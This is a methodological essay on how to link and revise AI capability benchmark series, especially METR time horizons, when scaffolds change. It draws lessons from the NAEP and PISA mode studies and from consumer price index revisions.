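In 2017, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) moved the NAEP reading and mathematics tests for fourth and eighth graders from paper to tablets. NCES assumed from the start that this would change the scores, so it gave the complete 2015 paper test again to a random group of students, while the others answered mostly the same questions on tablets. It also brought its own tablets and network, so that differences in schools' equipment wouldn't affect the results.

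In a letter to Louisiana's school superintendent, NCES (2018) reported that about 40,000 students in each subject and grade took the paper version and 150,000 took the tablet version. Staff assigned students at random within each school. The average share of correct answers was higher on paper by 3.7 percentage points in fourth-grade mathematics, 5.3 in fourth-grade reading, 2.9 in eighth-grade mathematics and 1.9 in eighth-grade reading.

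NAEP linked the scores in two steps. It first linked the 2017 paper test to the 2015 one through shared questions, which showed how much students had changed. It then used the random groups to link paper scores to tablet scores. NAEP couldn't use shared questions for the second step, because a question may be harder on a screen. When twelfth graders moved to tablets in 2019, NAEP found the average question 2.6 points harder in mathematics and 1.9 points harder in reading. It also included the uncertainty from linking in the published margins of error.

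A single national correction would be unfair if tablets affected some states more than others. NCES compared paper and tablet results in 52 states and other jurisdictions, for two subjects and two grades. Of the 208 differences, 21 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, but only two remained significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. In eight of the 21 cases, the paper results would have led to a different conclusion about the state's trend, and in seven of those eight, the state looked better on tablets.

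NCES concluded that a single correction was good enough. The evidence for this is strong nationally but weaker for individual states, where only about 500 students per state took the test on paper. In Louisiana, a 3-point gap in fourth-grade reading wasn't statistically significant. Superintendent John White worried about students who were less familiar with digital tests and asked outside researchers to analyze the data, according to Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year’s NAEP results?* (2018).

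### PISA's field trial and its critics

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world every three years. The OECD, which runs PISA, moved the test to computers in most countries in 2015, after a field trial in 58 national centers. The OECD describes the trial in *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study*. Each center aimed to test 1,950 students, with 23% taking old questions on paper, 35% taking the same questions on computers, and 42% taking new questions on computers.

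Most of the old questions were about as hard on computers as on paper. Most of the others became harder, by different amounts, and a few became easier. The OECD decided that a single adjustment to the scores was "pointless" and linked the two versions through the questions whose difficulty appeared unchanged. It then looked for remaining gaps between paper and computer in 57 national samples. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, it found two significant gaps in mathematics, one in reading and three in science. But it acknowledged that the samples were too small to detect small or moderate effects reliably.

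The education researcher John Jerrim and colleagues analyzed the trial data for three countries. According to Save Our Schools' *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, students scored lower on computers by an average across subjects of 22 points in Germany, 15 in Ireland and 11 in Sweden. Jerrim complained in his summary, FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison?* (2018), that little clear evidence from the trial had been published. An OECD official replied that the trial was not designed to measure the effect in individual countries, as Tes reported in *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact figures, but it also means the trial can't show that one correction suits every country.

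The question mattered in Germany, where the average science score fell from 524 in 2012 to 509 in 2015. In the trial, German students had scored 26 points lower in science on computers than on paper. The OECD had adjusted its published results for the switch to computers, so this gap doesn't prove that the fall was artificial. Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues (2020), in *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, found that the switch could have severely affected Germany's trend, while a new statistical model introduced in 2015 made little difference. They criticized the OECD for assuming, without checking, that computers affected every country equally.

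The OECD also publishes link errors, which measure the uncertainty that a link adds to comparisons across it. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives a link error in science of 1.51 points between 2015 and 2018, when most countries used computers both times, and 4.01 points between 2012 and 2018. The switch isn't the only reason for the difference, since the 2018 science questions were a subset of those from 2015. To compare two years, an analyst combines the link error with the standard errors of the two averages:

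$$SE_{\text{change}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2+LE^2}$$

If each average has a standard error of 2.5 points, a link error of 4.01 points raises the standard error of the change between them from 3.5 to 5.3 points. Testing more students would reduce the standard errors of the averages but not the link error.

NAEP's design suits a scaffold change better than PISA's. NAEP used its main assessment to measure how computers affected whole scores, whereas PISA relied on a smaller trial to identify questions that computers didn't affect. A maintainer with a few dozen models has little chance of proving that a new scaffold doesn't affect a particular task.

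### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing two complete versions of a test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between them. A new scaffold often comes with a larger token budget and a new platform, so a maintainer who wants to explain the link has to separate their effects. One way is to change one part at a time, as in this invented plan.

| Version | Platform | Token budget | Scaffold | Models to run |
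|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 8 million | A | All overlap models |
| Step 1 | New | 8 million | A | Three |
| Step 2 | New | 16 million | A | Three |
| New | New | 16 million | B | All overlap models |

Linking the old and new series requires testing only the first and last versions. Testing the intermediate versions shows which changes caused the difference, and three models are enough to reveal a large effect. The order of the changes matters if they interact. If the token budget is raised before scaffold A is replaced with B, and only B makes good use of the extra tokens, the larger budget will appear to have no effect and B will appear to account for the whole gain. Running B with the old budget on the same three models would show this.

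The maintainer should also rerun the old scaffold during the study instead of relying on stored scores, as NAEP did when it repeated its 2015 paper test in 2017. Since the original runs, a developer may have changed how it serves a model, or a website that a task needs may have changed. If the rerun differs from the stored score by more than noise can explain, something besides the scaffold has changed, and a link based on stored scores would wrongly include that change in the estimated effect of the scaffold.

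### Choosing the overlap models

NAEP needed two large groups because each student took only one version. A model can be tested on both, but there are far fewer models than students.

The overlap should include weak, middling and strong models, since a link estimated only on strong ones can't show whether the new scaffold also helps weak ones. Recent models matter most for extending the series because they are the most similar to the models it will measure next. The overlap should also include models from several developers, in case a scaffold suits one company's models unusually well.

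Models from one developer may respond alike, which makes them less informative than the same number of unrelated models. Survey statisticians calculate the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(k-1)\rho$$

Here *k* is the number of models per developer, and *ρ* is the correlation between the effects of the new scaffold on two models from the same developer. With 32 models from four developers and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, so the 32 models give about as much information as ten unrelated ones. Adding a fifth developer may therefore help more than adding a ninth model from one of the first four.

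### Running the study

Both scaffolds should attempt the same tasks with the same budgets, unless the budget is one of the changes under study. Mixing the runs on the two scaffolds in random order also helps. If all the runs on the old scaffold finish in one week and all the runs on the new one in the next, an outage in the second week will look like an effect of the scaffold.

A small trial should come before the main runs. In PISA's trial, fewer than 2% of the questions had software errors, and some schools had faulty computers or USB keys. The OECD dropped the faulty questions from its analysis and repaired what it could before the main test. A maintainer can run two or three models on a few dozen practice tasks and read the failures for commands that hang, answers that the scoring script rejects and runs that end without an answer.

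Staff should inspect both scaffolds with equal care, because repairing only the new one would give it an advantage that would appear in the link. Once the main runs begin, they should not change either scaffold. If they have to repair a serious fault, they should rerun every model on the repaired version, because a partial rerun would mix results from two versions of the scaffold under one name.

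Before seeing any results, the maintainer should write down:

- which models and tasks the study will include, and how many runs of each;
- which failures justify excluding or repeating a run;
- whether the link will be a single factor or a line with its own slope;
- how far models' gains may differ before a single factor is no longer acceptable;
- how the analysis will correct for multiple comparisons.

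In NAEP, the last item reduced the number of significant state gaps from 21 to two. An analyst who chose the correction after seeing the results could have supported either conclusion.

### How many models a link needs

Suppose the maintainer wants to know the link factor to within 10%, with 95% confidence. On a logarithmic scale, the margin is log 1.1, or 0.0953. If the models' log ratios have a standard deviation *s*, the required number of models is approximately

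$$M=\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{0.0953}\right)^2$$

The five models that METR ran on both Vivaria and Inspect gave a standard deviation of about 0.27. At that value, the bridge study would need 31 models. The number rises to 34 because the study has to estimate the standard deviation itself.

The next table gives the margin for smaller studies, including that allowance. The last column converts the margin to calendar time, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

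| Overlap models | The true link could be larger or smaller by a factor of | Margin in days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.40 | 63 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 36 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 24 |
| 34 | 1.10 | 18 |

Few maintainers could run 34 models, which would take 68,000 runs at about 1,000 per model on each of the two scaffolds. METR re-estimated only 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1. Ten models would take 20,000 runs and leave a margin of about five weeks. That is acceptable if the series will run for years, but too wide to tell whether progress sped up last quarter.

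The 0.27 is very uncertain because it comes from five models. A 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.16 to 0.77, so the required number of models could be from 11 to about 250. A maintainer can start with ten or so models, recalculate the standard deviation and then decide how many more to run. The plan should set this rule in advance so nobody stops as soon as the link looks convenient.

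### What repeated runs can and can't reduce

Models' ratios differ partly because the scaffold really helps some more than others, and partly because each run involves chance. If the real differences have variance $\sigma_u^2$, and chance adds variance $\sigma_e^2/r$ to each ratio when every task gets *r* runs per scaffold, the variance of the average log ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/r}{M}$$

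Adding runs reduces only the error from chance, while adding models also reduces the error from real differences between models. Suppose that with six runs per task, real differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 and chance has one of 0.18. Because the variances add, the combined standard deviation is the observed 0.27. This split is invented to show how runs and models can substitute for each other.

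| Runs per task on each scaffold | Models needed for a 10% margin | Models × runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 135 |
| 6 | 31 | 186 |
| 12 | 24 | 288 |
| Unlimited | 17 | – |

Using more models with fewer runs each is cheaper, if enough models exist. If they don't, repeating runs helps up to a point, but in this example a study with fewer than 17 models could not reach the 10% margin, however many times it ran each one.

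The maintainer can estimate how much chance contributes by comparing a scaffold with itself. This means randomly dividing the six runs of each task into two sets of three and calculating a time horizon from each set. Half the variance of the log ratios between the two sets' time horizons estimates the variance due to chance in a comparison with six runs on each side. The OECD did a similar check in its trial by comparing odd-numbered schools with even-numbered ones. National averages differed about as much between these arbitrary halves as between the paper and computer tests.

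Neither more models nor more runs can show how the link would change with different tasks, because every overlap model attempts the same ones.

### The audit's power calculations

In an August 2026 audit of forecasting data, Costa asked how many shared models a study needs to detect a change in slope. The link between METR's two versions had a slope of about 1.2. A slope of 1 would mean that a single factor is enough to link them. Costa calculated each link's power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size.

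The METR link used seven shared models, which gave it 63% power to detect a slope as far from 1 as the one observed. To reach the customary 80%, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25. A second link, between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, used six models. On one common scale its slope was 0.976, close to the value of 1 that would indicate no change, but the link had only 6% power to detect so small a difference, and the 95% interval ran from 0.793 to 1.159.

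Costa estimates that detecting a departure of 0.1 from a slope of 1 with 80% power would require 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link. The calculation for the link factor, which concerns the level of the series, also gave 31, but this is a coincidence. A slope of 1.1 would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 119, so an error of this size matters to a forecaster.

These estimates assume that future overlaps will have the same noise and the same spread of scores, though the maintainer controls the spread. Placing half the models at each end of the range that METR's seven models covered would cut the number of models needed roughly in half. But a study with no models in the middle couldn't show whether the relationship is a straight line, so it makes sense to put most of the models near the ends and a few between them. Costa likewise recommends choosing shared models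 across the whole range of scores and from several model families.

### Models that can't be rerun

The overlap between two versions of a series can shrink quickly. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 kept only 14 of the original 33 models, including 11 of the 17 that had been state of the art at release and three of the 16 that had not. METR chose to leave out models that were far behind the frontier. Those are easier to add back than models that have been withdrawn or can't use a modern scaffold.

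When a developer announces that it will withdraw a model, the maintainer has a last chance to run it. METR took that chance with o1-preview and one version of GPT-4, but only on the old platform. A maintainer who expects to switch scaffolds within a year should run a departing model on the best available draft of the new scaffold. The draft may differ from the final version, but the maintainer can measure that difference later by running a few models that are still available on both.

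A modern scaffold requires tool requests in a set format that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not trained to use. An adapter could translate their plain text into tool requests, but then their scores would come from a different scaffold than the other models' scores. The maintainer could estimate the adapter's effect by running a newer model with and without it, but that model may not need the adapter, so the result might not apply to GPT-2. It is safer to leave these models on the old scaffold and label their converted scores as estimates.

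Models that score near zero or near the maximum provide little information about the effect of changing scaffolds, even if they can run on both. Suppose a weak model passes 2 of 200 tasks on the old scaffold and 4 on the new one. Its score has doubled, but if the passes are independent, a 95% interval for the ratio of new to old scores runs from about 0.4 to 11. Estimates for strong models are also imprecise when a suite has too few hard tasks. METR's original suite had 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times the estimate. A maintainer should therefore add harder tasks before the bridge study and run them on both scaffolds.

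For a model that can't be rerun, the maintainer can only apply the average link, and the converted score is much more uncertain than the link's margin of error. If ratios vary with a standard deviation of 0.27, an individual model's ratio could differ from the average by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. A retired model with a converted horizon of 40 minutes might have scored anywhere from 24 to 68 minutes on the new scaffold. Adding models to the overlap improves the estimate of the average but doesn't narrow this range.

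### Archiving models and scaffolds

NAEP couldn't give the 1986 test to the students of 1984 as they were then, so it had to compare the versions on new students four years later. AI evaluators can retest the original model, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change in storage. A maintainer who has the weights of a 2024 model can run that same model on a scaffold written in 2027.

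This works only if the rest of the set-up is preserved too. The archive should contain the old scaffold's code and prompts, the exact versions of the software it depends on, the settings used to run the model, the tasks and the scoring script. Tasks that use the web also need saved copies of the pages. The maintainer should test the archive periodically by repeating an old result, since a missing component is much easier to replace after six months than after three years.

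Anyone can store an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, but none of the 35 in Costa's records had a time horizon from METR, which produces the best-known series. Costa proposes a sentinel panel, a fixed group of open-weight models that evaluators test repeatedly. Evaluators could run five or six such models, from several developers and of different strengths, on every new scaffold. The results would link the first version directly to the latest, however many versions came between. On an unchanged scaffold, the panel's scores should also stay the same apart from noise, so a shift would indicate a fault in the platform or the scoring.

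A sentinel panel can't replace the other overlap models, because closed models may respond to a new scaffold differently from the models in the panel. Each bridge study should include both panel models and closed models and compare their gains. Archiving closed models depends on their developers, who would have to keep retired versions running or restore them for evaluators when a series changes its scaffold.

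## Deciding when to switch and how to revise the published history

A bridge study shows how to link two scaffolds, but maintainers still have to decide how often to switch. If they wait too long, new models are tested on outdated software, but each switch adds another link with its own error. At each switch, they also have to decide what to do with the scores already published.

### Balancing an old scaffold against link error

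A simple calculation shows how the two costs trade off. It is an illustration, not an established method.

Suppose the best available scaffold improves steadily, so that a frozen one falls behind at a rate *g* per year, measured in natural logarithms of the time horizon. If *g* is 0.3, a scaffold frozen for a year gives a new model a horizon 26% shorter than the best scaffold would. Each switch needs a link with a standard error of *s*. Over *T* years, the maintainer makes *k* switches at equal intervals. Just before each switch, the newest score falls short by *gT/k*. If the errors of the links are independent, their variances add up, so a comparison between the first and last models carries a link variance of *ks²*. The maintainer wants to minimize

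$$L(k)=k\,s^2+\left(\frac{gT}{k}\right)^2$$

The first term grows with every switch, and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where its derivative, $s^2-2g^2T^2/k^3$, is zero:

$$k=\left(\frac{2g^2T^2}{s^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect on five models gave an *s* of 0.12. If *g* is 0.3 and the period is three years, *k* is 4.8, or about five switches. The table converts both errors to days of progress, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

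| Switches in three years | Standard error from the links | Shortfall just before a switch | Total *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 days | 170 days | 0.824 |
| 3 | 39 days | 57 days | 0.133 |
| 4 | 45 days | 43 days | 0.108 |
| 5 | 51 days | 34 days | 0.104 |
| 6 | 56 days | 28 days | 0.109 |
| 8 | 64 days | 21 days | 0.128 |

Four, five and six switches give almost the same total, so the choice among them hardly matters. A single switch in three years is much worse, with a total eight times the minimum.

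Five links add less uncertainty to the trend than METR's estimate already has. A horizon that doubles every 131 days doubles about 8.4 times in three years. Over that period, the accumulated link error, with a 95% margin, would put the measured doubling time between 120 and 144 days. METR's own interval in Time Horizon 1.1 is wider, at 107 to 161 days, and mainly reflects the choice of tasks.

### What the formula leaves out

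A risk assessor cares about the newest score and would switch whenever a better scaffold appears, while a researcher who compares models released years apart cares more about link error. The formula weights shortfall and link error equally, and it uses the largest shortfall, which occurs just before a switch. Using the average squared shortfall between switches instead reduces the best number of switches from about five to about three.

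The formula also assumes that each scaffold helps every model equally. If that were exactly true, a frozen scaffold would measure the models' progress correctly, and the only reason to switch would be to get the newest score right. If new scaffolds favor new models, both a frozen scaffold and a link that uses a single factor distort the trend. Suppose each link has a bias of 0.05 in the same direction, on top of its random error. After five links, the bias alone equals 47 days of progress. Including it in the formula lowers the best number of switches to four, although a link with its own slope would be a better remedy.

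The links may not be independent either. If the same models run on every version, a lucky score on scaffold B makes the link from A to B too high and the link from B to C too low, and the two errors cancel in the chain. A fixed panel of open-weight models would therefore let a maintainer switch scaffolds more often without accumulating as much error.

The cost of the runs pushes the other way. Suppose the maintainer can afford to run 25 models on pairs of scaffolds over the three years, which would take about 50,000 runs with a suite like METR's. More switches then mean fewer models for each link. If a link's variance is $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of models behind it, the best number of switches for a total of *N* models is

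$$k=\left(\frac{g^2T^2N}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/4}$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.27, as in METR's comparison, this gives about four switches with six models each.

Finally, the calculation treats every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that this does not hold between 2 and 30 minutes, so the calculation suits the leading models of 2026 better than those of 2023.

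### Measuring how fast a scaffold goes stale

The result depends heavily on *g*, and 0.3 is only a guess. The next table keeps *s* at 0.12 and the period at three years. Its last column shows how much longer a model's horizon would be on the best available scaffold at the time of the switch.

| *g* per year | Best number of switches | Months between switches | Gain available at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
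| 0.05 | 1.5 | 25 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 16 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 7.7 | 5 | 26% |

Some evidence on coding scaffolds points to the top of the table. Liu and Han found that a year-old version of Claude Code scored about as well as the current one with the same model, and METR found no significant gain from replacing its own scaffolds with Claude Code or Codex. Neither experiment rules out that scaffolds age faster on other kinds of tasks or when a new type of model arrives. METR had to change its scaffold for o1-preview because that model worked differently from its predecessors, which METR could not have predicted from the date alone.

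A maintainer can measure *g* by keeping one scaffold frozen and comparing it every six months with the best alternative. Each comparison should use several current models and the same tasks and budgets. If the frozen scaffold was the best one available when it was frozen, the gap starts at zero, so the maintainer can plot the average log gain against the scaffold's age and fit a line through zero whose slope is *g*. Four comparisons over two years, each as precise as METR's five-model test, would estimate *g* to within about 0.09, which is enough to tell 0.3 from 0.1.

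Every comparison should include one or two old models, to show whether the gap is growing for all models or only for new ones.

The last column of the table suggests a more flexible rule than a fixed schedule. The gain at which switching becomes worthwhile ranges from 11% to 26%, varying much less than *g*, so a maintainer could switch whenever a new scaffold lengthens current models' horizons by about 20%. But a five-model comparison has a standard error of about 12%, so noise alone could trigger a switch or hide the need for one. It would be sensible to treat a 20% gain as a signal to run more models, and to switch only if the gain remains about that large.

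### Switching before the old tasks run out

A maintainer may also have to switch because the tasks have become too easy. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to measure the original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. By March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours.

Few long tasks were available to constrain the upper end of the curve, so that estimate depended on details that should hardly matter. When METR assumed the model had succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better than the real one. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which extended it to longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours and 11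 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks.

If Opus 4.6 were the only model linking the old suite to a new one, the link would include the full effect of errors this large. The difference between 12 hours and 9 hours equals 54 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A maintainer should run the bridge study while several strong models still fail a good share of the hardest old tasks.

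When new tasks and a new scaffold are both nearly ready, introducing them together requires one link instead of two. Two separate links with the same standard error would have a combined standard error 41% larger than that of one link.

### Three policies for the published past

After switching scaffolds, a maintainer can leave the published scores unchanged and splice the new ones onto them, rerun old models on the new scaffold and replace their scores, or publish both versions. US consumer price statistics include an example of each approach, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates several indices for different uses.

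The Bureau doesn't revise past values of its main index, for all urban consumers, when it adopts a new method. Until 1983, it measured the cost of owning a home partly through house prices and mortgage interest. It then switched to an estimate of the rent that owners would pay for their own homes, but didn't recalculate earlier years. Wage contracts, government benefits and inflation-linked bonds depend on consumer price indices, so revising past values would mean reconsidering payments already made. The published history therefore mixes methods. Official inflation for 1980 is still 13.5%, partly because the old method included mortgage interest and mortgage rates were soaring.

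Researchers who want to compare 1980 with today can use a retroactive index, the R-CPI-U-RS, which applies most of the current methods to the years since 1978. By this measure, inflation in 1980 was about 11%. The Bureau can't go back and collect different prices, so it estimates how the newer methods would have changed the old figures. The Bureau updates this series as methods change and leaves the official index as it was.

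A third approach is to revise on a schedule, as the Bureau does with the chained index. This index accounts for shoppers switching between products, which requires spending data that arrive months after the prices. The Bureau therefore publishes an initial value each month, revises it quarterly and makes it final about a year later. Users know from the start which values are provisional.

Leaving old scores unchanged is the cheapest policy for a capability series, and it keeps cited scores easy to find. But those scores can then be adjusted to the new scaffold's level only through a link, which may be wrong for an individual model. Rerunning the old models gives actual measurements, which the Bureau can't obtain for 1980. However, the models that are still available, or that the maintainer can afford to rerun, may not represent the original set. Time Horizon 1.1, for example, left out most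 of the models that had not been state of the art at release.

Publishing both the original and the rerun scores gives readers a stable record and a consistent one. It takes little more work than publishing the rerun alone, since the original scores already exist. The maintainer must still choose which version to put on the main chart. A trend chart should use the rerun scores where possible, because its readers want to compare models. Someone checking whether a developer kept a promise made in 2025 needs the scores as they stood in 2025.

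When a model comes out just before a switch, the maintainer could publish its score on the old scaffold at once, label it provisional, and announce when a score on the new scaffold will replace it. This is better than delaying the result for months or changing it later without warning.

### How METR revised its series

When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, its web page let readers switch between the original series, which ends in November 2025, and the new one. METR also released the data behind each.

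For the long trend, METR compromised by combining the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new scores for later models. It marked the three old points in two colors and again got a doubling time of 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks, because the three oldest points were carried over unchanged and strongly influence the slope of a line that starts in 2019. METR noted that the combined trend was slightly less linear than the old one. The versions clearly differed over shorter periods. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days in the old version and 89 in the new one.

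Applying an estimated link to the three old models would not have been safer. The mean–sigma link from the earlier comparison of seven models would turn GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds into about a quarter of a second. That change alone would shorten the average doubling time between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 18%. But GPT-2's horizon is more than 100 times shorter than any used to estimate the link, so there is no reason to trust the result. The best option is to start the new trend in 2023 and show the older models as a separate segment, with the combined line as a rough guide.

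Readers can easily mistake a revision for news about AI. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, called the faster growth estimates the most relevant news in the January update. It put growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. But the old version already showed a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which implies growth of about 10 times a year. The revision made the acceleration somewhat steeper. METR's release included a table of old and new doubling times for the same periods, which helps readers separate the effect of the revision from changes in AI progress, though not exactly, because the two versions include slightly different models.

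### Correcting mistakes

Fixing a mistake calls for a different policy from adopting a new method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting by removing a penalty. This lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to just under 12, a difference equal to 36 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Keeping the higher figure on the chart for the sake of stability would have helped nobody, since METR had never intended to include the error.

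The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same distinction. It doesn't revise past values of its main index when its methods improve, but in September 2000 it corrected the values for January to August of that year after finding an error in how it adjusted rents for air conditioning.

A correction should cover every version that readers might compare. If a maintainer fixes the new series but leaves the same error in the old one, the link between them changes even though nobody has rerun a model. This may be why Costa's audit found a smaller slope than the January figures imply. The maintainer should also keep the uncorrected file, with its date, so that others can reproduce analyses that used it.

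METR listed the correction in a dated update log, which also records each new model. The entry mentions a regularization mistake but not how much the figures changed, which METR explained in a separate note. Adding the largest change to the entry would let anyone who had cited the 14.5-hour figure see at once that it had changed.

Some changes fall between correcting a mistake and adopting a new method. METR tried several other reasonable ways to fit the curve, and they lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A version with the same slope for every model predicted held-out results best. If METR adopted it, the previous curve would have been less accurate rather than wrong. Since refitting needs no new runs, a maintainer can apply such a change to the entire history and publish the old and new figures together.

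Revised human completion times work in a similar way. Time Horizon 1.1 changed the time estimates for 26 tasks. For 13 of these, nothing else changed, so METR could in principle have reused the old runs. The other 13 also had new task definitions and needed new runs. Updating many human times at once could move the whole series a long way. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Maintainers who revise these times should recalculate every version, or the revision will look like a jump in AI capability.

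### The November 2026 update

METR's November update changed the series again. In its title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The update covers much longer tasks, as well as work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

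For the longer software tasks, linking to Time Horizon 1.1 makes sense because both versions are meant to measure the same ability. The link should be based on models whose old horizons were well below 16 hours, because METR considered the old suite unreliable beyond that. This excludes the newest models, which the old suite can't measure precisely. Any change of scaffold between the two versions would need its own comparison on shared tasks.

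The judgment tasks have no counterpart in the old suite, so they should form a new series that isn't linked to the old one. They also add a new source of drift, because staff may become stricter or more lenient over the years. METR could check for this by storing the models' submissions and having later staff rescore a sample of them, mixed with new ones so that the scorers don't know which are old.

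### What to publish with each switch

A release should let an outsider undo the maintainer's choices and make different ones. The table gives an invented example for a switch from scaffold A to scaffold B.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scaffold versions | A 3.2 and B 1.0, with code, prompts and settings for both |
| Budgets | 16 million tokens per run on both scaffolds, with no time limit |
| Overlap scores | Ten models from five developers, with the results of every run on each scaffold |
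| Link | Multiply horizons on A by 1.15 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39) |
| Differences between models | Log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.27; a plot shows each model's gain against its release date |
| Break | A vertical line on the chart at March 1, 2027, with hollow points for converted scores |
| Past versions | Dated files of every earlier release, and a log of what changed and by how much |
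| Trend | Old and new doubling times for the same models over the same period |

The code matters because the same scaffold name can refer to very different software. Results for individual runs let others drop a faulty task or fit another curve. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. For a scaffold switch, the most useful plot would show success rates by task length on both scaffolds, so that readers could see whether B helps mainly on long tasks.

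The interval for the link has to appear in comparisons as well as in the technical notes. Suppose an old model had a horizon of 100 minutes on A, and a new one has a horizon of 230 minutes on B. The link converts the 100 minutes to 115, so the new model's horizon appears to be twice as long. But uncertainty in the link alone could put the ratio anywhere from 1.65 to 2.43. If the old model wasn't in the overlap, its own response to B is also unknown, which widens the range further.

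Dated versions also protect anyone who attaches consequences to a score. US tax law has used the chained price index to adjust tax brackets since 2018, and it specifies by date which published values count, so later revisions don't change past tax bills. A developer who promises extra safeguards for models that reach a certain time horizon could likewise specify which version of the series applies, and state whether a revised score can trigger those safeguards after a model's release.
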